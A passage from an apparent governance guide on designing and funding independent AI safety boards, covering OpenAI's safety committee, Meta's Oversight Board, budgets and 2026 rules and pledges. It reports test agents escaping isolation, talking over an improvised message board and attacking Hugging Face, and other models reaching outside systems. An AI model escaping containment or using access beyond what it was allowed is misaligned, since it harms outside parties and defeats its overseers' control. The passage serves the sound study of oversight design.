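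The same overlap makes the committee's powers less secure. The nonprofit must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement does not require California's consent. The attorney general could argue in court that weakening the committee breached the promise that it "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. A founder could avoid that dispute by requiring the regulator's consent to such changes, and by letting the committee hire its own lawyers and sue in the nonprofit's name.

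### Management decides first

The committee comes late in OpenAI's release process. Under the Preparedness Framework, as Stokel-Walker describes it, the steps are:

1. The internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The committee can then intervene.

The committee has the final say on releases, according to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

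Reviewing a release after management has approved it helps a committee of part-time directors, because staff can fix obvious problems before the members spend time on a model. But by then the chief executive has approved the release, and other staff may already be preparing for the launch. The members must find a reason to reverse that decision, and most of their evidence comes from the people who made it. The published terms don't entitle them to see test results before management decides.

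The committee's source of evidence may also have changed. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had studied whether models had dangerous capabilities, shortly before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Other staff may have taken over the work, but a committee that relies on one team for its information should have a say before the company closes that team.

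### The delays Kolter described

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, it asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

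This was sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, but he has an interest in showing that his committee works. The quoted passages do not identify the models, the concerns or the length of the delays. They also omit how many releases the committee had reviewed in its first 20 months, so readers cannot calculate from them how often it intervenes.

The requests for information may be the more useful finding for a founder. They suggest that a committee can slow a release without a formal confrontation, provided staff believe the committee will not finish its review until they answer. A board could not delay a release this way if its notice period ran out whether or not the company had answered.

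The company complied with both formal requests, so these cases do not show what would happen if it refused. A company can easily accept a short delay when its own staff share the concern. A delay would be harder to accept if management considered the launch safe and commercially urgent.

### The committee and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, based mostly on OpenAI's own disclosures, includes several points at which the committee might have stepped in:

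| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated from one another began using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the cyber tests after patching the server |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16 |
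| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

None of these decisions was about a release, so a committee that reviewed only finished models would have had nothing to review until the attack was over. OpenAI's committee also oversees safety in model development and can require "mitigation measures", so it could probably have told the company to pause the tests in June if it had known about them.

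OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the attack, but it has not said whether members heard about the earlier warnings, and there is no public evidence that they did. The company took about a week to realise that its agents were behind the attack, so management could not have told the committee this during that week. A founder should require staff to report any escape from a test environment to the committee within a day, even if they think they have fixed the problem.

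In November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the 2025 agreement, so the case may reveal what the committee knew without settling what its approval right covers.

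### What the critics found

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026. Its five authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They regard the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", but they also give OpenAI credit where they find evidence for it.

One assessment rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including the committee's power to halt releases, and potentially noncompliant on three, and gave partial or undecided ratings on four. It rated OpenAI "presumed compliant" on the other eight, mostly without public evidence either way, which suggests that outsiders can verify little.

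The assessment makes three main criticisms of the committee, in addition to its unclear role before the Hugging Face attack:

- OpenAI has not explained what counts as a safety and security decision. The authors ask, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.
- The committee has no visible staff of its own, although the company must give the nonprofit the resources it reasonably needs. The nonprofit has announced hires for grantmaking and general operations but none for oversight.
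- Only Kolter, of the ten directors then on the nonprofit's board, did not also sit on the company's board. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

The criticism about staff is the strongest, because part-time directors cannot follow thousands of test runs. Taylor testified at the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" while the company "ensures safety". Taylor's account describes the company's daily work accurately but omits the committee's job of checking that work.

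The suggestion that OpenAI may have broken the mission-only rule is less convincing. The evidence offered is the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but directors who thought only of the mission could still have missed the danger. Minutes or emails showing why the directors made their decisions would be much better evidence.

Directors who serve on both boards are a problem even without misconduct. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. She still considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to distribute grants. Directors on both boards also know more about the company's plans, but the chair has the right to attend the company's meetings and can learn much of this there without owing a duty to its shareholders.

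OpenAI does not seem to have answered the assessment point by point. In August it said it would update the Preparedness Framework, which was then 16 months old and did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release. Сизов reports that TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents, but OpenAI did not reply. The closest thing to a reply is the nonprofit's announcement of a new committee member.

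### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. The Foundation argued that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and any matters involving OpenAI.

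His appointment partly answers the criticism about overlap. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". If "current" meant someone already in office in 2025, a newcomer would not count. Delaware's wording avoids this problem. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which calls the appointment "the bare minimum", accepts that it met California's requirement.

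If the rest of the committee has not changed since 2024, it now has five members, and three of them sit on both boards. Under an ordinary majority rule, Kolter and Christiano would need the vote of one of those three to impose a delay. OpenAI has not published the resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders do not know whether a majority rule applies.

Christiano joined the OpenAI board without softening his views. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year. By November he thought 10% was closer to the truth than 1%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also called on developers to pause work on better training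 algorithms, which he thinks thieves could quickly steal. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

It is a good sign of independence that a member can openly call for the industry to stop some of its main research. But his proposal concerns research, and under the agreement, the strongest measure the committee can require is halting a release. The committee might argue that its oversight of model development lets it pause research too, but the company could dispute that.

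Christiano also wrote that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI took a step in that direction in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which brings in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could give the committee information that doesn't come through management, especially if the assessors report to it directly.

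The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, but no report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include each use of the committee's power to delay and the contract behind the approval right. The agreement requires neither, so the company could publish a report that doesn't mention the committee.

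### Which features have faced a test

The table covers public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Feature | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Two formal requests without pushback, according to Kolter | Management refuses to postpone an important launch |
| Delaying by asking for information | Many occasions, according to Kolter | Staff do not want to hand over the evidence |
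| Halting a model that is within the thresholds | No confirmed case | The model passes OpenAI's framework, but the committee still says no |
| Contractual approval right | The contract is unpublished | The company acts without approval, and the nonprofit goes to court |
| Mission-only rule | The directors' reasons are private | A court or attorney general examines the records of a disputed decision |
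| Chair who is not on the company's board | In place since the restructuring | He opposes a release that the directors on both boards support |
| Oversight of training and testing | A role in the Hugging Face investigation, but no known role before the attack | The committee pauses a test before it causes harm |

OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public, in 2027 or sooner, could make several of these tests more likely. Once the shares trade publicly, news of a delay could lower their price within minutes, and directors would hear from angry investors the same day. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale. OpenAI could do this most convincingly by publishing the contract before the sale.

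## Paying for the board without giving the company control over it

A board with strong legal powers can still be weak if the company controls its money. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, has no visible staff of its own, so its part-time members depend heavily on the people they oversee. A founder has to work out what the board will need to buy and fund it in a way the company cannot easily use as a threat.

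### What a board spends money on

A board's main costs are its members, staff, outside experts and meetings. Each gives whoever pays for it a different kind of leverage.

If the company pays members directly, it can offer them less when their terms come up for renewal. If it lends the board employees, they may avoid annoying the company's managers because they hope to return to a good job there. Axon's board avoided this staffing problem because an outside group, the Policing Project, did its research, ran its meetings and drafted its reports.

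The power a company gains by paying for the board's experts is easier to overlook. If the company has to approve each contract, it can turn down a tester it considers too strict, or take three weeks to reply while the board's deadline passes. Meetings cost much less than experts, but a board that needs the company to pay for travel cannot easily meet without the company knowing.

### Six sources of money

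| Source | How the payer can apply pressure | What happens if payment stops |
|---|---|---|
| Annual grant from the company | Cut next year's grant after an unwelcome decision | The board has a year or less |
| Multi-year funding through a trust | Offer a smaller renewal, or none | The board lasts until the trust is empty |
| Endowment | Very little, unless the company influences how the trust invests | The board can continue indefinitely |
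| Philanthropy | Attach conditions to the next grant | The board has until the grant ends |
| Levy shared among companies | The largest payer threatens to leave | The board shrinks unless the others pay more |
| Contractual claim on the company's resources | Argue about what the board needs, or deliver it late | The board may have to go to court |

An annual grant suits a small advisory board whose members have other jobs. It is a poor choice for a board that can delay a release, because the company could respond to a delay by reducing the next grant.

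Philanthropic funding removes the company's direct leverage, but donors change their priorities, and some may own shares in AI companies. A charity would also be covering a cost that the company's own products create. Donors are most useful for starting a board or paying for an independent review of its work.

A levy spreads the cost among several developers. Suppose a shared board costs $20 million a year and developers pay in proportion to revenue. A developer with half the combined revenue would pay $10 million and could threaten to halve the budget by leaving. Capping each developer's share at 30% would limit the loss from one departure to $6 million a year, and the board could hold a reserve to cover that loss for a year or two.

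The levy should not depend on the number of models the board reviews, since the board would then earn more when developers released more models. Fees for individual cases make more sense for settling disputes. The Oversight Board reported that its trust gave a one-time grant to help set up Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes over content on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. EU law allows such bodies to charge platforms for the cases they decide.

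### How Meta has paid for its Oversight Board

Meta's board shows both the strength and the main weakness of multi-year funding through a trust. These are the contributions made public so far:

| Year | Amount | Period covered |
|---|---:|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | The board's first years |
| 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million | Extended funding through 2027 |
| 2026 | $13 million, according to press reports | Extended funding through 2028 |

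The Oversight Board said the second contribution was irrevocable, like the first, and Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described it as a three-year commitment. The contributions add up to $323 million. If the trust spends all of it by the end of 2028 and earns nothing on its investments, it will have spent an average of about $35 million a year. Recent spending is probably well below that.

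The cuts began before the latest dispute. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) mentions "targeted budget cuts" as well as the $30 million top-up. In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions and 48 recommendations. At $35 million a year, each decision would have cost more than $500,000. This measure is crude, because a single recommendation can change the rules for billions of users, but a company looking for savings might still question the expense.

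On April 2, 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. One option was for the trust to break with Meta and create a new body to serve other platforms. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) noted that Meta had spent the previous year dismantling much of its content moderation and handing more of the work to AI and users.

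In late May, Meta agreed to additional funding that secured its Oversight Board's operations through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). The $13 million figure in heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* comes from Reuters. The new money postponed the funding problem by a year, and there seems to be no public commitment for 2029.

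Making the trust irrevocable protected only past contributions, so none of this required Meta to take money back. Once a company announces that it will contribute less, the managers have to dismiss staff early to make the remaining money last.

Meta can also reduce the board's work by referring fewer cases and policy questions to it, as Platformer reported it was doing. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases. Meta's board can keep working with few referrals because users send it far more cases than it can hear. Only eight of the 2024 cases came from Meta. A safety board has no comparable supply of user appeals, so the company must be required to submit its models.

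The board depends on Meta for money but still comments publicly on the company's decisions. In September 2026, it told Facebook to take down deepfakes of a councillor in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner, and issued nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). In October, its co-chairs issued a public statement on Meta's handling of elections and of the "No Kings" Instagram account (Oversight Board, 2026). This is decent evidence that members still criticise the company that pays for their work, but it doesn't show whether they avoided other cases or softened their language during the funding talks.

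### Which parts of Meta's arrangement to copy

The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) keeps Meta out of most spending decisions. The managers of the board's service company can fund its work from the trust without Meta's approval. The individual trustees can hire lawyers and advisers at the trust's expense. If they conclude that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression. Meta helps choose those organisations but does not get the money back.

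Other terms are less helpful. The trustees may recommend that Meta contribute more, but Meta can refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". The only extra payment it must make is for the managers' insurance if the trust cannot afford it. Meta also receives the trust's accounts every month for its own financial reporting, so in a negotiation it knows almost exactly how long the board can keep operating without new money.

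Each year, the trust needs Meta's approval to change its investment plan. If Meta refuses, the old plan continues, so this power is limited. A safety board should still choose its own investments and avoid shares in AI developers. A board whose fund owned shares in the company it oversees could reduce its own budget by delaying a model.

Each trustee receives $200,000 a year and the chair receives $220,000, both adjusted for inflation, so Meta cannot pay a cooperative trustee more than a difficult one. But near the end of a trustee's term, or early in a new one, Meta can end that trustee's pay by directing them to resign without giving a reason. A founder should copy the fixed fee but not give the company this power to remove trustees.

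The board's co-chairs recently joined the managers of the service company, which gives board members a say in the budget. But only the individual managers, who are also the trustees, can draw money from the trust.

### OpenAI's promise to supply what its nonprofit needs

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General takes almost the opposite approach to Meta's rule on top-ups. It describes a contract that requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including employees, access to AI models and research, and administrative support. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The contract cannot end without the nonprofit's written consent.

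Suppose the safety committee wants six engineers to examine a model for three months and the company offers two. The nonprofit's board could decide that the work needs six, and the company would have to provide them. Under Meta's trust agreement, the trustees could only ask for the money to hire them.

The clause has several limits:

- The nonprofit's board makes the decision, not the safety committee, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.
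- The company could argue in court that a request was unreasonable.
- Access to research must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property, which gives the company grounds to restrict it.
- Engineers on loan would still be the company's employees. The agreement does not clearly promise cash to hire independent ones.

A founder could improve the clause by letting the safety committee decide what it needs and take the value in cash. Under the same agreement, when the nonprofit gives notice of certain major transactions, such as a change of control over the company, the attorney general may choose experts to review them, and the nonprofit must reimburse the reasonable cost. A safety board could use the same rule for tests before a release, so that whoever pays the experts does not choose them.

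### How large a fund has to be

Suppose a board costs $6 million a year and its fund earns 4% a year after inflation. If the fund pays each year's costs at the end of the year, the amount needed for *n* years is:

$$6 \times \frac{1-1.04^{-n}}{0.04}$$

For six years this is about $31 million. To pay the same amount indefinitely, the fund must cover the cost from its returns alone, which takes $6 million ÷ 0.04, or $150 million. Lower returns make a large difference over long periods:

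| Years of funding | Needed at a 4% return | Needed at a 2% return |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | $17 million | $17 million |
| 6 | $31 million | $34 million |
| 10 | $49 million | $54 million |
| 20 | $82 million | $98 million |
| Indefinitely | $150 million | $300 million |

Meta's 2022 contribution of $150 million, meant to last its much larger board three years, would have supported a $6 million board permanently.

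An endowment gives the strongest protection, and it can survive a bad year on the stock market. If a $150 million fund fell to $120 million, the board could cut its budget to $4.8 million and continue indefinitely, or keep spending $6 million for about 41 years. But a company may refuse to give up so much money at once, especially for an untested board. The endowment would also keep funding a bad board, whose members would have little reason to improve.

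A six-year fund that the company tops up every year is a good compromise. After the first $31 million, the company contributes about $4.7 million a year to restore the fund to six years' costs, and investment returns cover the rest. If the company stops contributing after an argument, the board still has six years to do its work and look for other money, which is longer than most executives will want to wait for it to close.

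### A sample budget

This budget is for a nine-member board at a frontier developer, with members working 15 to 20 hours a week. The prices are illustrative.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---:|
| Eight members at $150,000 and a chair at $180,000 | $1,380,000 |
| Staff director | $350,000 |
| Board secretary and a lawyer, at $250,000 each | $500,000 |
| Four technical staff at $400,000 each | $1,600,000 |
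| Administrator | $120,000 |
| Four outside reviews at $250,000 each | $1,000,000 |
| Office and secure computers | $350,000 |
| Four meetings in person at $50,000 each | $200,000 |
| Insurance, accounting and routine legal advice | $250,000 |
| Reserve for emergencies | $250,000 |
| **Total** | **$6,000,000** |

The eight staff cost almost twice as much as the members. A founder who needs to reduce the budget could save $300,000 by cutting the board from nine members to seven. This would do less damage than cutting the technical staff, because without them the members would have to rely on the company's summary of its own tests.

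The budget assumes that the company gives the board free model access and computing power for tests. It also doesn't cover lawsuits. The sample contract requires the company to pay the board's reasonable legal costs, but the board would still need money to start a case. A separate reserve of perhaps $2 million would make its threat to sue more believable.

For comparison, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, requested $14.4 million for fiscal year 2024, according to its *Financial Reports*. The sample budget is less than half that, so it is probably modest for a board that has to understand frontier models.

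### Whether pay weakens independence

Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting attended, and travel expenses. A member who attended both of the year's official meetings earned $15,000. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work.

A large fee can make members reluctant to resign. A professor who earns $150,000 from a university and the same from a board would lose half her income by leaving. Nine members of Axon's board resigned in protest in 2022, when each had at most about $15,000 a year to lose. Members with six-figure fees might have hesitated longer. A founder could keep paying members for three months after they resign, which would reduce the loss without making resignation profitable.

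Leaving members unpaid creates worse problems than paying them, because only people with savings or a generous employer could spend 15 hours a week on the work, and that employer might have its own interest in the company.

The company's ability to change members' pay probably matters more than the amount. Two-thirds of an Axon board member's pay depended on meetings, so a company that paid this way and scheduled the meetings could reduce members' income by holding fewer of them. A fixed annual fee, with deductions only for unexplained absences, avoids this. Every member except the chair should receive the same amount, and nobody on the board should receive bonuses or paid consulting work from the company.

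Shares are the worst form of payment. If a member held $1 million in company shares and news of a delay lowered the price by 5%, voting for the delay would cost that member $50,000.

### Terms that protect the budget

A founder could add these terms to the sample contract:

> 12. Each January, the Company shall top up the Board's trust to cover the next six years of the Board's budget. An accountant chosen by the trustees shall calculate the amount.
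> 13. The budget starts at $6 million a year and rises with inflation. Any further increase needs the Company's agreement. The Company may reduce the budget only after publishing its reasons and giving three years' notice.
> 14. Each member receives a fixed fee in cash for the whole term. The Company may not give members shares, options, bonuses or other paid work.
> 15. The Board may hire staff, lawyers and outside testers without the Company's approval.
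> 16. Each year, the Board shall publish its accounts and state whether it had enough money to do its work.

Clause 13 protects the company from a board that keeps enlarging itself, while the notice period prevents a sudden funding cut in the middle of members' terms. But a board facing a new kind of risk might need more money than the company will agree to. An independent arbitrator could settle such disputes, or the contract could use OpenAI's rule and let the board decide what it reasonably needs.

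Clause 16 adapts a rule from Britain's Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), which must assess in its annual report whether ministers gave it enough money, and has wide discretion over how it does so. Such an assessment cannot force anyone to pay, but it warns the public before the board has to dismiss its staff.

Other signs that a company is gaining control through money include:

- Renewals cover shorter periods, or the company leaves them until the last few months.
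- Funding talks begin soon after the board delays a release.
- The board's staff are on the company's payroll, or company managers assess their performance.
- The company must approve each expert review, or insists on choosing the expert.
- The board has money for outside tests but keeps relying on the company's summaries because contracts take too long to arrange.
- Members receive extra fees for projects that the company assigns to them.

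## Laws and pledges that call for board-level oversight

Most of the designs so far depend on a company's consent, but governments have begun to put parts of them into public rules. The main examples are the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Companies choose whether to sign the Code and the accord, which both call for board-level oversight. SB 53 is binding but only requires companies to describe how they govern themselves.

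### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this some other way.

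The Code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, and the eighth concerns who is responsible for systemic risk. The Code treats a company as having properly assigned responsibility if it does the following, as appropriate to its risks:

- **Oversight:** A committee of directors, or another suitable independent body such as a council or board, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
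- **Ownership:** The executives who run research and product development manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps them and checks their work. This person may not also run research or products.
- **Assurance:** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the oversight body whether the company's risk management is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

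Smaller companies may give the oversight role to a single director. Directors must also make sure the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

"Another suitable independent body" could include many of the designs in earlier sections, such as an external ethics board. But the Code does not define independence for this purpose or set voting rules.

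The Code also commits signatories not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This duty falls on the company as a whole, so executives can make the decision while the committee only oversees the process. The Code therefore does not give the committee authority to delay these steps.

By August 1, 2025, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Nvidia was not on the Commission's list of signatories.

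From August 2, 2026, the Commission can fine these providers for breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not mention a risk committee. A signatory that abolished its committee would lose an easy way to show compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act itself.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its governance rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

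These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its safety processes. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not prescribe any particular governance practice.

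A developer can disclose its governance by writing that senior managers review every release, or that a committee of independent directors can stop a release. In either case, it does not have to create a board or committee it does not already have.

The second developer has taken on more legal risk, however. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that does not follow its own framework. The second developer could face a penalty if it released a model without going to its committee, while the first could lawfully release the same model after a managers' meeting. SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change.

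*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind the law, which is that companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The report says one choice California faces in implementing the law is how detailed these frameworks should be. For governance, a useful minimum would be to name who makes each release decision and who can overrule it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks, so California's choice could influence theirs.

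One provision of SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. Officers and directors accused of wrongdoing in a report do not receive it. The provision lets directors learn of dangers without relying on what the chief executive chooses to tell them, although a quarterly update could arrive long after a model's release.

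### The White House accord

The accord came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had reached systems outside their test environments. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

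Through the accord, Meta and Nvidia joined the developers that had pledged some form of board-level oversight. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's Code but are not among the six companies in the accord.

The text, much of which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), describes four layers of "controls and audits":

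1. The company sets up internal controls. These monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
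4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees this work and makes sure that the company fixes the problems found. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The layers resemble the three lines model, but the second layer has one team both check controls and follow up on them. A team that helped fix a control may be reluctant to report that it still does not work, so a company would do better to separate the two jobs.

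The fourth layer addresses a weakness that earlier sections described at OpenAI, where directors depended on the chief executive's appointees for information. Under the accord, the committee also hears from the auditors and technical teams. The promise to prevent hacking is not limited to finished models, so it should cover tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Reactions differed on how much the accord had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as "deliberately light-touch" industry self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

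### What the companies have signed, scheduled and done

The September text set no dates. On December 3, representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on several. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| Signed on September 29 | Scheduled on December 3 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timeline by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
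| Internal checking team | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent committee of directors | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

None of these deadlines had arrived by December 6, and no step had been publicly confirmed as complete at all six companies. Some companies already had a committee or outside evaluators, so they may be able to meet a deadline without creating anything new.

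The pledge about the committee has the weakest wording. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House said the companies had "agreed" to form the team and hire the auditor, and had "committed" to having the minimum standards in place. For the committee, it said only that they "will aim to" have it meet to review compliance with the accord, so a company whose committee first met after January could still say it had aimed for that date.

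The dates also limit what the committee could do at its first meeting. An auditor hired on December 31 would have at most a month to examine a frontier developer before the meeting, and has no deadline for reporting. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the deadline for the meeting, so a committee that met earlier in January might not have them. The committee could check that the company had hired the right people, but probably not whether the controls worked. A deadline for the committee to receive its first external audit would be a better test of progress.

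The December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX acquired earlier in 2026. The committee would therefore presumably consist of SpaceX directors, who also oversee the company's rockets and satellites. At least one member should know enough about AI to question the auditor.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The task force cannot enforce the accord on its own because it has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The signatories accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026), but set no date or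 condition for doing so.

The accord also does not define an "independent" director. If a company used Nasdaq's test, which allows independent directors to own the company's shares, a committee member could lose money when the committee delayed a model.

It also does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing, or limit the audit to a few minor risks and present the result as a general endorsement. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of the assessors' work. Her company sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but her objection is sound, because a committee of part-time directors has to rely heavily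 on its auditor and needs to know who else pays that auditor.

The text does not explicitly give the committee the power to delay a release. Committee members could argue that they need this power to ensure that the company fixes a problem. Management could reply that it will fix the problem after the launch. The text allows both readings, and the company's own rules would determine which one prevailed.

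The accord leaves voting to those rules and to state company law. One company could require two votes for a three-member committee to act, another could require all three, and both would comply.

A company could fill most of these gaps by adding terms like these to its bylaws:

The Committee has at least three members, and the Company shall publish the test of independence it applied to them. The external auditor may not assess controls it helped to design, and shall send its full report to the Committee and to management at the same time. If a report identifies a serious risk to the public, the Company shall not release the model, or continue the test that revealed the risk, until a majority of all Committee members accept that the Company has dealt with it. The board of directors may change these terms only by a two-thirds vote, and shall publish any change at least 30 days before it takes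 effect.

The third term would probably meet the most resistance, because it turns a committee that receives reports into one that can stop a launch. A company that found this too strong could instead let the committee delay a launch for a limited time.

### How the three texts compare

| Feature | EU Code, safety and security chapter | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Binding law | Voluntary |
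| Board-level oversight | A committee of directors or another independent body | No duty to have any | An independent committee of directors |
| Definition of independence for that body | None | None | None |
| Internal checks | A separate executive monitors risk, and internal audit or an equivalent gives assurance | The company describes its own practices | An internal team checks the controls |
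| External checks | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions, and other outside assurance as appropriate | The company describes how it uses outside assessors | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Power to delay a release | The company may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable, but the committee gets no veto | None for a board | None stated |
| Voting rule | None | None | None |
| Information for directors | Assurance about how well the company manages risk | Employees' reports and the company's responses, every quarter | Reports from technical teams and auditors |
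| Penalty | Fines for breaking the AI Act, up to 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

The Code sets out responsibilities in the most detail, and its separation of risk monitoring from product development is the most useful rule for a founder to copy. The accord is firmer on external audit of the controls, which the Code calls for only "as appropriate". Neither contains the voting rules or the explicit delay authority that Schuett and colleagues regarded as important design choices.

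SB 53 could give the accord some legal force. If a signatory described its new committee in the framework it publishes in California, and promised there to consult the committee before each major release, the Attorney General could seek a penalty when the company failed to do so. The promise would be voluntary, and a $1 million penalty would be small compared with the revenue from a major model. But the Attorney General could enforce the promise without waiting for Congress to turn the accord into law.

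## Which recommendations developers have adopted

A company can have a safety board without following most of what the blueprints recommend. This section compares developers using ten tests, which cover the main design decisions and are meant to be specific enough that two readers would apply them in the same way.

| Recommendation | Test for "adopted" |
|---|---|
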